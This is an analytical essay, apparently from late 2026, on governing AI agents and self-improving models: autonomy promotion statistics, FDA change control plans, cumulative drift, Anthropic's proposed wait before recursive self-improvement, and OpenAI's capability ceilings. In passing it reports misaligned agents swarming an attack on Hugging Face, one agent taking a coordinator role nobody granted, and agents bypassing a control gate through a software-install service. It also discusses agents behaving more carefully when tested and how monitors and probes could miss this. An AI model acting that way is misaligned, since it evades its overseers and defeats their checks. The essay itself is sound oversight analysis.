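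The company can run some of these trials after deployment. With 3,000 clean trials, it could justify 10,000 actions on the first day. If it checked all of these and found no failures, it would have 13,000 clean trials and could justify about 43,000 actions on the second day. Continuing this way, it could justify 188,000 on the third day, 814,000 on the fourth and more than a million on the fifth. Statistically, the company could therefore promote the agent quickly, but only if people or reliable software checked every action before the next step. If each reviewer checks 96 actions a day, checking the fourth day's actions would take about 8,500 reviewers. If the company instead checked a random 1,000 actions a day, it would need ten or eleven reviewers and about ten months to collect the 300,000 trials.

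Even these figures are too favourable if the trials fall short of the ideal in any of several ways:

- **Reviewers miss failures.** If they notice only three in four, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.13 per cent.
- **The tasks are too similar.** If the 3,000 tasks are really 30 kinds of request repeated 100 times, and the agent treats each kind the same way, the company has tested only 30 independent cases. It could then fail on nearly 10 per cent of kinds of request.
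- **More agents bring new behaviour.** Testing agents one at a time couldn't have revealed what OpenAI's agents would do once they found each other.
- **Somebody was helping.** If a supervisor corrected the agent during the trials, the clean record belongs to both of them.

California's mileage rules illustrate the last problem. Suppose a car completes 50,000 miles with a safety driver and never crashes, but the driver has to take control ten times. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 driverless cars, each covering 100 miles a day, would meet about twenty such situations daily with nobody at the wheel. Many would be harmless, but the crash record wouldn't show how many. This is why disengagement reports matter and why California requires another 50,000 miles without a driver.

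A manufacturer can show little about serious accidents from mileage alone. Even if the car completes the required 50,000 miles without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as one per 17,000 miles, or six a day for the fleet. American roads see roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven, so a manufacturer would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars did at least as well. Driving 50,000 miles can expose common faults but is unlikely to produce anything like the Cruise accident. For rare events, the DMV has to rely on the safety case and on limiting the fleet until there is more evidence.

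### Why promotion is easier than demotion

A company benefits as soon as it promotes an agent, because it needs fewer supervisors. Demoting the agent means interrupting customers and finding people to check its work again. The company may also have to admit that it promoted the agent too early. Over time, companies would tend to promote agents more readily than they demote them, even if the evidence for each were equally good.

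According to Zheng and colleagues, ExxonMobil can demote a system from A3 to A2 without reassessing its capability. Their two examples describe the levels at which systems started, but neither includes a demotion.

An outside issuer would be less tempted, unless developers paid it and could switch to another issuer. The DMV could suspend Cruise partly because the agency didn't earn money from the rides. Permits that expire, as California's first testing permits did after a year, would also help because the company would have to justify keeping its level. Feng and colleagues' certificates need renewal only when the agent or its environment changes.

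Smaller penalties may also make demotion more likely, because a regulator that can only suspend a permit might hesitate to act on a minor fault. An amended version of the California Legislature's *CA AB1777* proposed incremental measures for violations that don't call for full suspension, and the new power to restrict a fleet serves the same purpose. The insurance that Boddy and Joseph propose would give companies a financial reason to choose a lower level, but insurers would need records of past losses to set premiums, and few exist for AI agents.

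Graduated autonomy works only if the lower level remains available. Cruise could return to testing with safety drivers because it still had a permit to do so. A company that moves an agent to a higher level of autonomy should likewise keep enough reviewers to run it at the level below.

### Agents that behave differently when tested

A car drives no better because it is being tested, although its manufacturer may choose easy roads. An AI agent may recognise a test and behave more carefully, which could explain why GPT-6 Astra's results differed so much between OpenAI's and AISI's scope tests. If so, 3,000 clean tests would be no evidence of how the agent behaves in real use, and the promotion arithmetic would fail completely.

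Boddy and Joseph propose using probes to monitor an agent's internal activity, which is presumably harder to disguise than its actions. This might work, but developers would train the probes on scenarios they had staged, so someone would still have to show that the probes work outside those scenarios.

A simpler remedy is to judge agents on real work at a lower level of autonomy, much as California judges cars on public roads. The company can record each action the agent proposes before a supervisor reviews it, and count the proposals that would have caused harm. This doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an agent that knows it needs approval may propose safer actions than it would take alone. After promotion, the company can keep reviewing a random sample of its actions that the agent can't predict, but it will then still need some of the supervisors the promotion was supposed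 to make unnecessary.

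## Approving changes in advance: medical devices that learn

A permit or safety test applies to a system as it was when examined. If the system keeps learning, its users will eventually rely on a different one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A manufacturer that wants to make significant changes generally has to apply again.

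This works for a hip implant, but it discourages manufacturers from improving software that reads scans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of new assessments in the EU often leads manufacturers to sell devices whose AI model never changes. A frozen model can also become unsafe, because its accuracy gradually falls as patients, equipment and clinical practice change.

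The FDA's solution is the *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. California's permits let a company do more as evidence comes in, but a change control plan specifies the required results in advance.

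### What a plan contains

Congress provided the legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a change that would normally need a new application doesn't need one if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts:

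- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of planned changes, each specific enough to test. They might include retraining on new data or supporting another type of scanner. The manufacturer also states whether software will make the changes automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. If a change fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it.
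- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a later edition, keeps the same three parts.

The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer must follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it. A device that departs from its plan would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. The plan is therefore a limit on adaptation that an outside body can enforce, unlike Singapore's framework or the AI companies' own safety policies.

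### What still needs a new review

Every change has to keep the device within its intended use. The FDA illustrates this with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while still detecting instability about as well | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
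| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Adding smartphones whose cameras meet set specifications | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving the software to patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Retraining to find more misplaced tubes | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

The new abilities in the right-hand column may be real improvements. In the FDA's example, the retrained monitor can predict instability, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

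A planned change can also need a new review if the manufacturer changes the method. In another example, the maker of ventilator software retrains it as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard (the best available evidence of each patient's true condition), so the FDA would require a new application. The FDA would generally also require one for a change to the plan itself, which prevents manufacturers from loosening their own limits.

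### A classifier with two floors

Suppose a device looks at photographs of skin lesions and flags possible cancers. Its *sensitivity*, the share of cancers it flags, is 92 per cent. Its *specificity*, the share of harmless lesions it clears, is 85 per cent. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the device on new photographs if sensitivity stays at or above 90 per cent and specificity stays at or above 80 per cent. The test set contains 500 cancers and 1,000 harmless lesions.

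The first retrained version scores 94 per cent for sensitivity and 86 per cent for specificity, so the manufacturer can release it.

Another version has 97 per cent sensitivity but fails because its specificity, 78 per cent, is too low. Among 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer, it would find five more cancers than the original device but raise the number of false alarms from 1,485 to 2,178. Some doctors might accept 693 extra false alarms to find five more cancers, but under the plan the manufacturer can't make that choice alone.

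A version can also pass by luck. One with a true sensitivity of 89 per cent has about a one in four chance of scoring at least 90 per cent on 500 cancers. A manufacturer that keeps retraining and testing on the same photographs will probably get a lucky pass eventually. The plan could instead require the lower end of the margin of error to be at least 90 per cent, so a version would need to score about 92 per cent. The FDA also asks manufacturers how they will stop developers from learning too much about reused test data.

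### How small updates add up

Now suppose one in ten of the cancers is on dark skin and the plan sets floors only for patients as a whole. Starting from the original device, each update lowers sensitivity by 3 points for patients with dark skin and raises it by 0.4 points for everyone else. Specificity stays the same.

| Version | Sensitivity, all patients | Patients with dark skin | Other patients |
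|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.0% | 92% | 92.0% |
| After 1 update | 92.1% | 89% | 92.4% |
| After 5 updates | 92.3% | 77% | 94.0% |
| After 10 updates | 92.6% | 62% | 96.0% |

Every update passes, and the overall score improves slightly. Yet the device now misses 38 per cent of cancers on dark skin, up from 8 per cent when the FDA authorised it. This is *cumulative drift*, in which small permitted changes add up to a large one that nobody approved.

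Comparing each version with the previous one probably wouldn't reveal the problem. The test set contains only 50 cancers on dark skin, so a drop of 3 percentage points means one or two more missed cancers, which could easily be chance. A comparison with the original would show that the device now finds 31 of the 50 instead of 46. The FDA therefore recommends testing each new version against both the original and the previous version. It also asks manufacturers which high-risk groups they need to check separately.

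*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update under such a plan. The updated version of Fibresolve, a system for diagnosing a lung-scarring disease, had to meet the same overall sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. For subgroups, the manufacturer compared the new version with the prior one. At the first update, the prior version is the original, so the choice between them makes no difference. By the tenth, a manufacturer that compared each version only with the one before it could miss the kind of drift shown in the table.

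Manufacturers can check only the groups they think of. An updated device that just meets the two floors would miss 10 per cent of cancers and wrongly flag 20 per cent of harmless lesions. If none of its mistakes overlap with the original's, the two versions will disagree on 18 per cent of cancers and 35 per cent of harmless lesions. Doctors would in effect be using a different device, even though its scores were similar.

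I think plans should also cap the share of cases that the original version judged correctly but the new version gets wrong. This would detect drift in groups nobody had named, and it wouldn't penalise a version for correcting the original's mistakes. In the example, a cap of 2 per cent of all cancers would have blocked the seventh update at the latest.

The law contains a partial safeguard against drift from one product to the next. Manufacturers bring many devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, section 515C requires a comparison with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA clears an updated version in a later application, other manufacturers can compare their devices with that version instead. The FDA asks for a summary of the earlier changes but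 doesn't intend to reassess whether they were adequate. The version used for comparison can therefore change over time, although FDA reviewers will at least see how the updated device performs when they review the later application.

### The European Union's version

Under the EU's AI Act, a change is a *substantial modification* if the provider didn't plan it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system changed in this way needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes are exempt if the provider defined them during the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

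The principle is much the same as in the United States, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. One provider might list data sources, floors and tests, while another might write only "periodic retraining to maintain performance", which would permit almost anything, including the drift in the table. Medical device providers must also follow the EU's separate device rules, whose concept of a significant change differs from the Act's. A proposed reform of those rules would add change plans like the FDA's.

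### How often manufacturers use plans

*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025. Few of them seem to have change plans. According to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026), *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43, or 5.4 per cent, had a change plan.

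*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7 per cent. Both counts of plans could be right, since 28 of the 43 could date from 2024. The samples probably differ more than the plan counts do, because 794 devices over three years averages about 265 a year, compared with 168 here. In both samples, most devices have no plan.

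Dabek and colleagues also found that 90 per cent of the plans' public documents reported a list of modifications, 83 per cent a protocol, 74 per cent a way of notifying users and 72 per cent an impact assessment. These figures don't measure how far the plans let a device change. To find that out, researchers would need to compare the performance floors in each plan with the device's original performance and with its performance after several updates.

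Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers are still unidentified. One likely barrier is that manufacturers have to know when they apply what they will later want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that makers of innovative devices often can't anticipate this, which would be a bigger problem for AI agents.

### Agents that gain tools, memory and roles

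The skin classifier still takes a photograph and returns a result after ten updates, but a general-purpose agent can gain a tool, store notes that affect its later decisions, or start directing other agents while it is running.

Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*, distinguishes two kinds of system. *Bounded* agentic systems can plan, delegate and act, but only within limits set in advance on what they can see, which tools they can use, what they can affect and when they must stop. They can't take on new roles. *Governable adaptive* systems can go beyond those limits, but only as far as explicit rules allow. For example, an agent that fills in forms could begin to coordinate other agents if the rules permitted it and the delegation was explicit.

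Alglave considers both kinds hard to control with today's technology, and thinks the adaptive kind is harder. One reason is that language models can wrongly treat material they are reading as instructions, as the checking agent did with the printer's invoice.

A change plan would suit a bounded agent fairly well. A company could let its purchasing agent use a newer model or another supplier's catalogue after the agent handled 500 past orders correctly. Letting it make payments would need a new review. For an adaptive agent, the plan would need rules for how the bounds could change, and testing every arrangement those rules allowed would be much harder.

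McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, explains why the rules tend to fall behind. One boundary encloses everything a system can do, and the other encloses everything its rules cover. Different people usually maintain the two, so some actions have no rule and some rules apply to actions the system can't take. McCann calls rules for impossible actions "theater" because they can make a company feel safer without preventing any harm.

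Each new tool makes the gap harder to close because agents combine tools in ways nobody planned. An agent can make 625 sequences of four tool calls with five tools (5⁴) and 10,000 with ten. If a company tests each tool separately, going from five tools to ten only doubles the number of tests, while the number of sequences grows sixteenfold.

McCann also relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science. It implies that no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether the program's actions will comply with a given rule, unless the rule allows everything or forbids everything. Companies can still check a particular agent or restrict what its programs can do, and McCann accepts that restricted languages may allow such checks.

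### Should agents have change plans?

The best reason to extend the method is that a plan lists what is permitted and requires a new review for everything else, so nobody has to anticipate every change. Before the attack on Hugging Face, one agent became the coordinator of hundreds of others, which nobody at OpenAI would have thought to forbid. Under a plan that listed permitted roles, the agent would have had no authority to do so.

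Software would need to enforce the list, as Singapore's framework recommends for other limits on agents. McCann proposes that programs should only be able to request actions, and that a single gate should check every request before anything happens. Perez suggested a similar separation for stopping agents. The gate can refuse any tool that isn't on the list without predicting what the agent will do with it. Companies might also be able to publish such limits without revealing trade secrets. Alglave points out that the chip designer Arm publishes a detailed description of how its processors may behave without disclosing how they work inside.

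But the gate works only if agents cannot bypass it, and OpenAI's agents communicated through a service intended for installing software. McCann concedes that most existing agent systems would need rebuilding, and that a gate will enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one. The gate also checks requests one at a time. McCann argues that combining two governed components produces a governed whole, but this means only that every action still passes through the gate. In Janssen's example of a trading firm, two actions that were each permitted leaked confidential information when combined.

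Testing is a more basic difficulty. The skin classifier has a narrow task, and doctors can eventually establish which lesions were cancers. A general-purpose agent may write a contract and then reorganise a database, and neither task has an agreed right answer. The agent also has no single intended use that a plan could preserve. A developer whose AI system is helping to build its own successor would find it even harder to describe the changes in advance.

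An agent's memory poses a further problem because it changes without a release that could be tested first. A manufacturer can hold back a retrained classifier until it passes its tests, but an agent's new note can affect its next action. The FDA is willing to consider plans for devices that update automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for such updates. A company could do something similar by copying the agent's memory every night, running a fixed set of tests on the copy, and restoring an earlier version if the agent failed. This would catch gradual drift, but not a harmful note that the agent acted on before that night's tests.

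I think change plans make sense for agents with a narrow job and results that someone can check, such as matching invoices to orders. A list of permitted tools and roles would still be useful for general-purpose agents, but passing a fixed set of tests wouldn't justify letting an agent extend that list itself. A person should approve each addition, and the company should keep the original version so it can measure how much the agent has changed and go back if necessary.

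## A waiting period before AI improves its successor: Anthropic's proposal

A change control plan requires a company to list changes in advance, which it can hardly do when its AI system helps to design the next one. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a cruder limit that does not require such a list. A company that trained a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models.

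### Recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop that can accelerate, because each faster round of research brings the next model sooner. The British mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, treats RSI as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters data, which he considers unremarkable. At the other end, which he calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor without any person taking part or understanding how, and the successor would do the same. He believes AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company would be unwise to try it.

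A company in full RSI would be in much the same position as Wiener's factory owner, who could stop his machines but didn't know when he should.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people a fixed amount of time to study each new model before it started work on the next one.

### From the September essay to five principles

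In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had already given two reasons for slowing down. AI's growing role in AI research had sped up progress since the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by AI company employees.

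Amodei did not want to stop development. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He argues that an extra year or two of alignment work with today's models could greatly reduce the risk. In September he asked for outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and talks with authoritarian governments. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that he wanted governments to grant limited antitrust exemptions so that competitors could agree on safety measures.

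In November he turned the plan into five principles for a US law, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) lists in detail:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or licensed private testers would test for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block training and internal use as well as release.
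3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with the same kind of access as employees would work inside every frontier company, much as supervisors do at some banks.
4. **A speed limit.** The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Work on safety and security would probably be exempt.
5. **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards each one required. It could block a model that passed a threshold without them, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

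The fifth principle resembles the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, except that a public agency would judge the safeguards. The speed limit differs because it would apply whether or not a model had a dangerous ability, so a new model would have to wait even if it passed every safety test.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports with approval that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. The speed limit is still only an outline. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei named no bill text, sponsor or committee for it.

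### Anthropic's own 14-day rule

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can use it for safety and security work immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

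The company also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the safety work wasn't ready. During the delay, Anthropic moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

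Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches is less impressed. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month on 26 October, as a risk for investors in its stock market listing documents. It then released two updated models on 9 November. But the disclosure makes it more likely that the delay was real, because false statements to investors can have legal consequences.

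### How much faster research has become

The case for a speed limit is strongest if AI is already accelerating AI research. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates that the share of research and development work its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic acknowledged that people still supervise this work and that its own models produced the ratings. If the same model rated both months too generously, both figures would be too high, but the rise could still be real.

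The share of the work that Claude does doesn't measure the rate of progress either. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, projects would take 74 per cent of the original time, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead.

In September Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. METR reached a more worrying conclusion two months later, after examining internal data and interviewing staff from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent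 of the speed-up to the use of AI, but cautioned that this number was also very uncertain. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, which fits the arithmetic above.

The two findings are compatible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, compares METR's estimate of 1.9 times with estimates of at least 1.5 times from September and 1.7 times from a later model's documentation. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, which outsiders can't test.

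METR also identified reasons to doubt its estimate. The tasks were easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Employees guessed speed-ups as high as twelvefold, but METR considered these guesses very weak evidence because they came from informal polls about individual productivity.

Even so, the result matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The margin of error runs from well below a doubling to well above it, so Anthropic could defend saying that it had or had not crossed the threshold. A mandatory wait would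 avoid this dispute because it would apply whether or not research had doubled in speed.

### A toy model of the wait

A simple model shows what a wait could do. The numbers are invented. Suppose that today's model needs 120 days to produce the next one, and that each new model does research 1.5 times as fast as the one before it. The second generation then takes 80 days, the third about 53, and so on:

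**120 + 80 + 53.3 + ... = 120 ÷ (1 − 1/1.5) = 360 days**

An unlimited number of generations would fit into 360 days. That is physically impossible, but it shows how quickly such a loop could become too fast for anyone to follow.

Suppose that all work on the next generation stops for *w* days after each model is finished. Even if research became instantaneous, each generation would take at least *w* days, which allows at most 365 ÷ *w* generations a year.

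| Wait | Models finished after one year | After two years | Maximum yearly rate in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| 14 days | 4 | 27 | About 26 |
| 60 days | 2 | 7 | About 6 |
| 90 days | 2 | 5 | About 4 |

A 14-day wait makes little difference while a generation still takes months, but it prevents the runaway at the end by limiting the pace to 26 generations a year. People may still be unable to keep up with that pace. METR's review of Anthropic took 78 days, long enough for five more models to appear at that rate. A review of a single model might be quicker, but a fixed wait keeps AI governable only if people can finish their checks within it. The agency's power to lengthen the wait is therefore at least as important as its initial length.

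For simplicity, the model also assumes that each generation needs the same amount of research and brings the same speed-up, that training adds no time, and that computing power never runs short. In reality, a long training run would slow the loop even without a legal wait, and a speed-up larger than 1.5 would make it run away sooner.

### Older models, exempt work and small steps

The cap depends most on the assumption that work stops during the waiting period. Amodei's rule would bar only the new model from doing research, so the company could continue with the previous one.

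With a 60-day wait, the first new model still appears on day 120. The old model does half of the research for the second model during the wait, and the first new model then does the other half in 40 days. The second model arrives on day 220, instead of day 260 if work had stopped during the wait. As the permitted models get faster, they can eventually build a successor before the newest model's wait ends. The fourth model appears around day 347, six days before the third becomes available for research. By day 457 the company has eight models, compared with three if all work had stopped during each wait.

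So the limit of six a year no longer holds. The wait still helps, because research must always rely on models at least 60 days old, which prevents unlimited progress within a fixed period. But people would get less and less time per model. A regulator could restore the limit by also forbidding a company to finish training a more capable model until the last one had completed its wait. This would be much more expensive for companies, because some of their researchers and computers might sit idle.

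The exemption for safety work creates another gap, because some safety work also improves capabilities. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is alignment work, but it may also make the model a better research assistant. Banning such work during the wait would defeat part of the wait's purpose, since the new model may be the best tool for finding its own faults. An evaluator could instead require the company to set aside any result that also improves capabilities until the wait is over.

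A company might also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, because the rule would cover only "significantly" more capable ones. Ten successive improvements of 4 per cent compound to 48 per cent. As with the skin-cancer software, the remedy is to compare each version with the last one that went through the full process.

That comparison needs a measure of capability. One candidate is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. If a company made a model much better at research through reinforcement learning alone, a rule based on pretraining loss wouldn't account for the improvement.

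### Is 14 days enough?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day rule hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that Anthropic would lose control after six more generations, so the rule would delay that by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, also wants immediate limits.

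By the same calculation, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days in total. That is close to the extra year or two that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's rule would add less than a quarter of a year. The number of generations is a guess, and older models could continue to make progress during the waits. But Amodei's estimate supports the longer wait much better than the one his company has adopted.

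Amodei's reason for not going further alone is competition. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and one of its employees spoke in September of early signs of recursive self-improvement, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei believes American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept working at full speed, two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead.

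He proposes to protect that lead with tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Hot Air doubts that this will work, because developers increasingly have alternatives to chips from the American company Nvidia. It also cites a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. A single index is weak evidence that the lead has vanished, but the smaller the actual lead, the harder it will be to persuade Congress to accept a long wait.

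### Would the law favour Anthropic?

Some critics see the proposal as *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Freedom Bunker quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who argues that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut others out. He also objects that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who could shut it down. Hot Air claims that the outside auditors aren't independent because their financial and personal ties to Anthropic are too close. Much of that piece is insinuation, but Congress would still have to decide who licenses and pays the evaluators. Amodei's version would allow the government to employ them directly.

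The charge fits some of the principles better than others. Testing and embedded evaluators cost about the same for a large company as for a small one, so Anthropic can afford them more easily than a smaller company could. But the speed limit would mainly slow whoever was in front, and a company still catching up wouldn't have to wait, provided the law defined the frontier narrowly.

According to a claim published by Hot Air, Anthropic's own lobbying material defined "frontier model" broadly, counting any model trained with 10²⁵ computing operations. The most advanced models now use about 10²⁷, so a threshold at 1 per cent of that level could cover many smaller developers.

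A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress was also weaker than Amodei's principles. Tech Trenches reports that only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, a step Amodei now opposes. An Anthropic policy lead said in October that the company would revise that part. It is unclear from this whether the company changed its mind or wanted different things in public and in private, so the wording of the next bill will be better evidence than either essay.

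Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a more general objection to the September plan. He accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself, particularly when Anthropic was winning the race. Amodei partly agrees, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

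### What governments have said

A mandatory waiting period would depart sharply from US policy, which has so far favored voluntary measures. President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors but is not legally enforceable. The Associated Press reported that Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

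China's position is mixed. Its AI Safety Governance Framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, a concern close to Amodei's. But after the September essay, a foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". This reaction is not surprising, because Amodei had combined his request for cooperation with a demand for continued export controls. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but incident reports would not show whether a company had waited 90 days.

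### Who could check

Outsiders currently can't tell whether Anthropic is keeping its 14-day rule. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei doesn't say whether anyone records which tasks use the new model during the wait, or whether anyone will publish those records. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research. Outsiders can't verify the pretraining delay either, because only Anthropic knows the original schedule and when training begins.

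Embedded evaluators could solve much of this. They could find out when a model finished training, read the log of every job that used it in the following days, and examine a sample of the exempt work. Researchers and their models shouldn't be able to alter the log, in line with Singapore's advice on agents. Evaluators would also need access to the company's full list of models, because the waiting period would never start for an undeclared model.

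METR's review shows the value and limits of such access. Anthropic gave METR test results for unreleased models, without which METR could not have detected as much acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it could show competitors how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but without the evidence the public has to take METR's judgement on trust. thezvi adds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet given its evaluators access that really matches an employee's.

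A government agency could see confidential evidence without publishing it, and unlike METR it could order a company to stop. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, wants companies to tell the government how much of their research loop they have automated. Such reports would help an agency decide when 60 days was no longer enough. Checking foreign companies would be much harder. Hot Air expects no Chinese company to let in Western auditors, and Amodei has warned that an authoritarian government might secretly break an agreement.

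## Capability ceilings tied to human understanding: OpenAI's proposals

Amodei's waiting period would delay a company's use of a new model for research but not limit how capable the model could be. In the same month, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers stop at an agreed level of capability until people had better ways to understand and monitor AI.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for a shared measure of capability and a first common limit. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed two broader principles.

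### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, and that later training mostly draws out what a model can already do. His main example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and when it switched to a model with better pretraining, the models began producing one important result after another. He thinks pretraining research could see a similar rush of results as soon as 2027. AI would also help with alignment and monitoring, but he doubts that work in those areas would advance fast enough to keep up.

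He therefore wants developers to agree on the first in a series of limits, and on a "concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI that they must reach before going past it. The limit would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other measurements. His one example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

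The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki gave no figure or start date for the first limit. He also didn't specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

### Altman and Brockman's two principles

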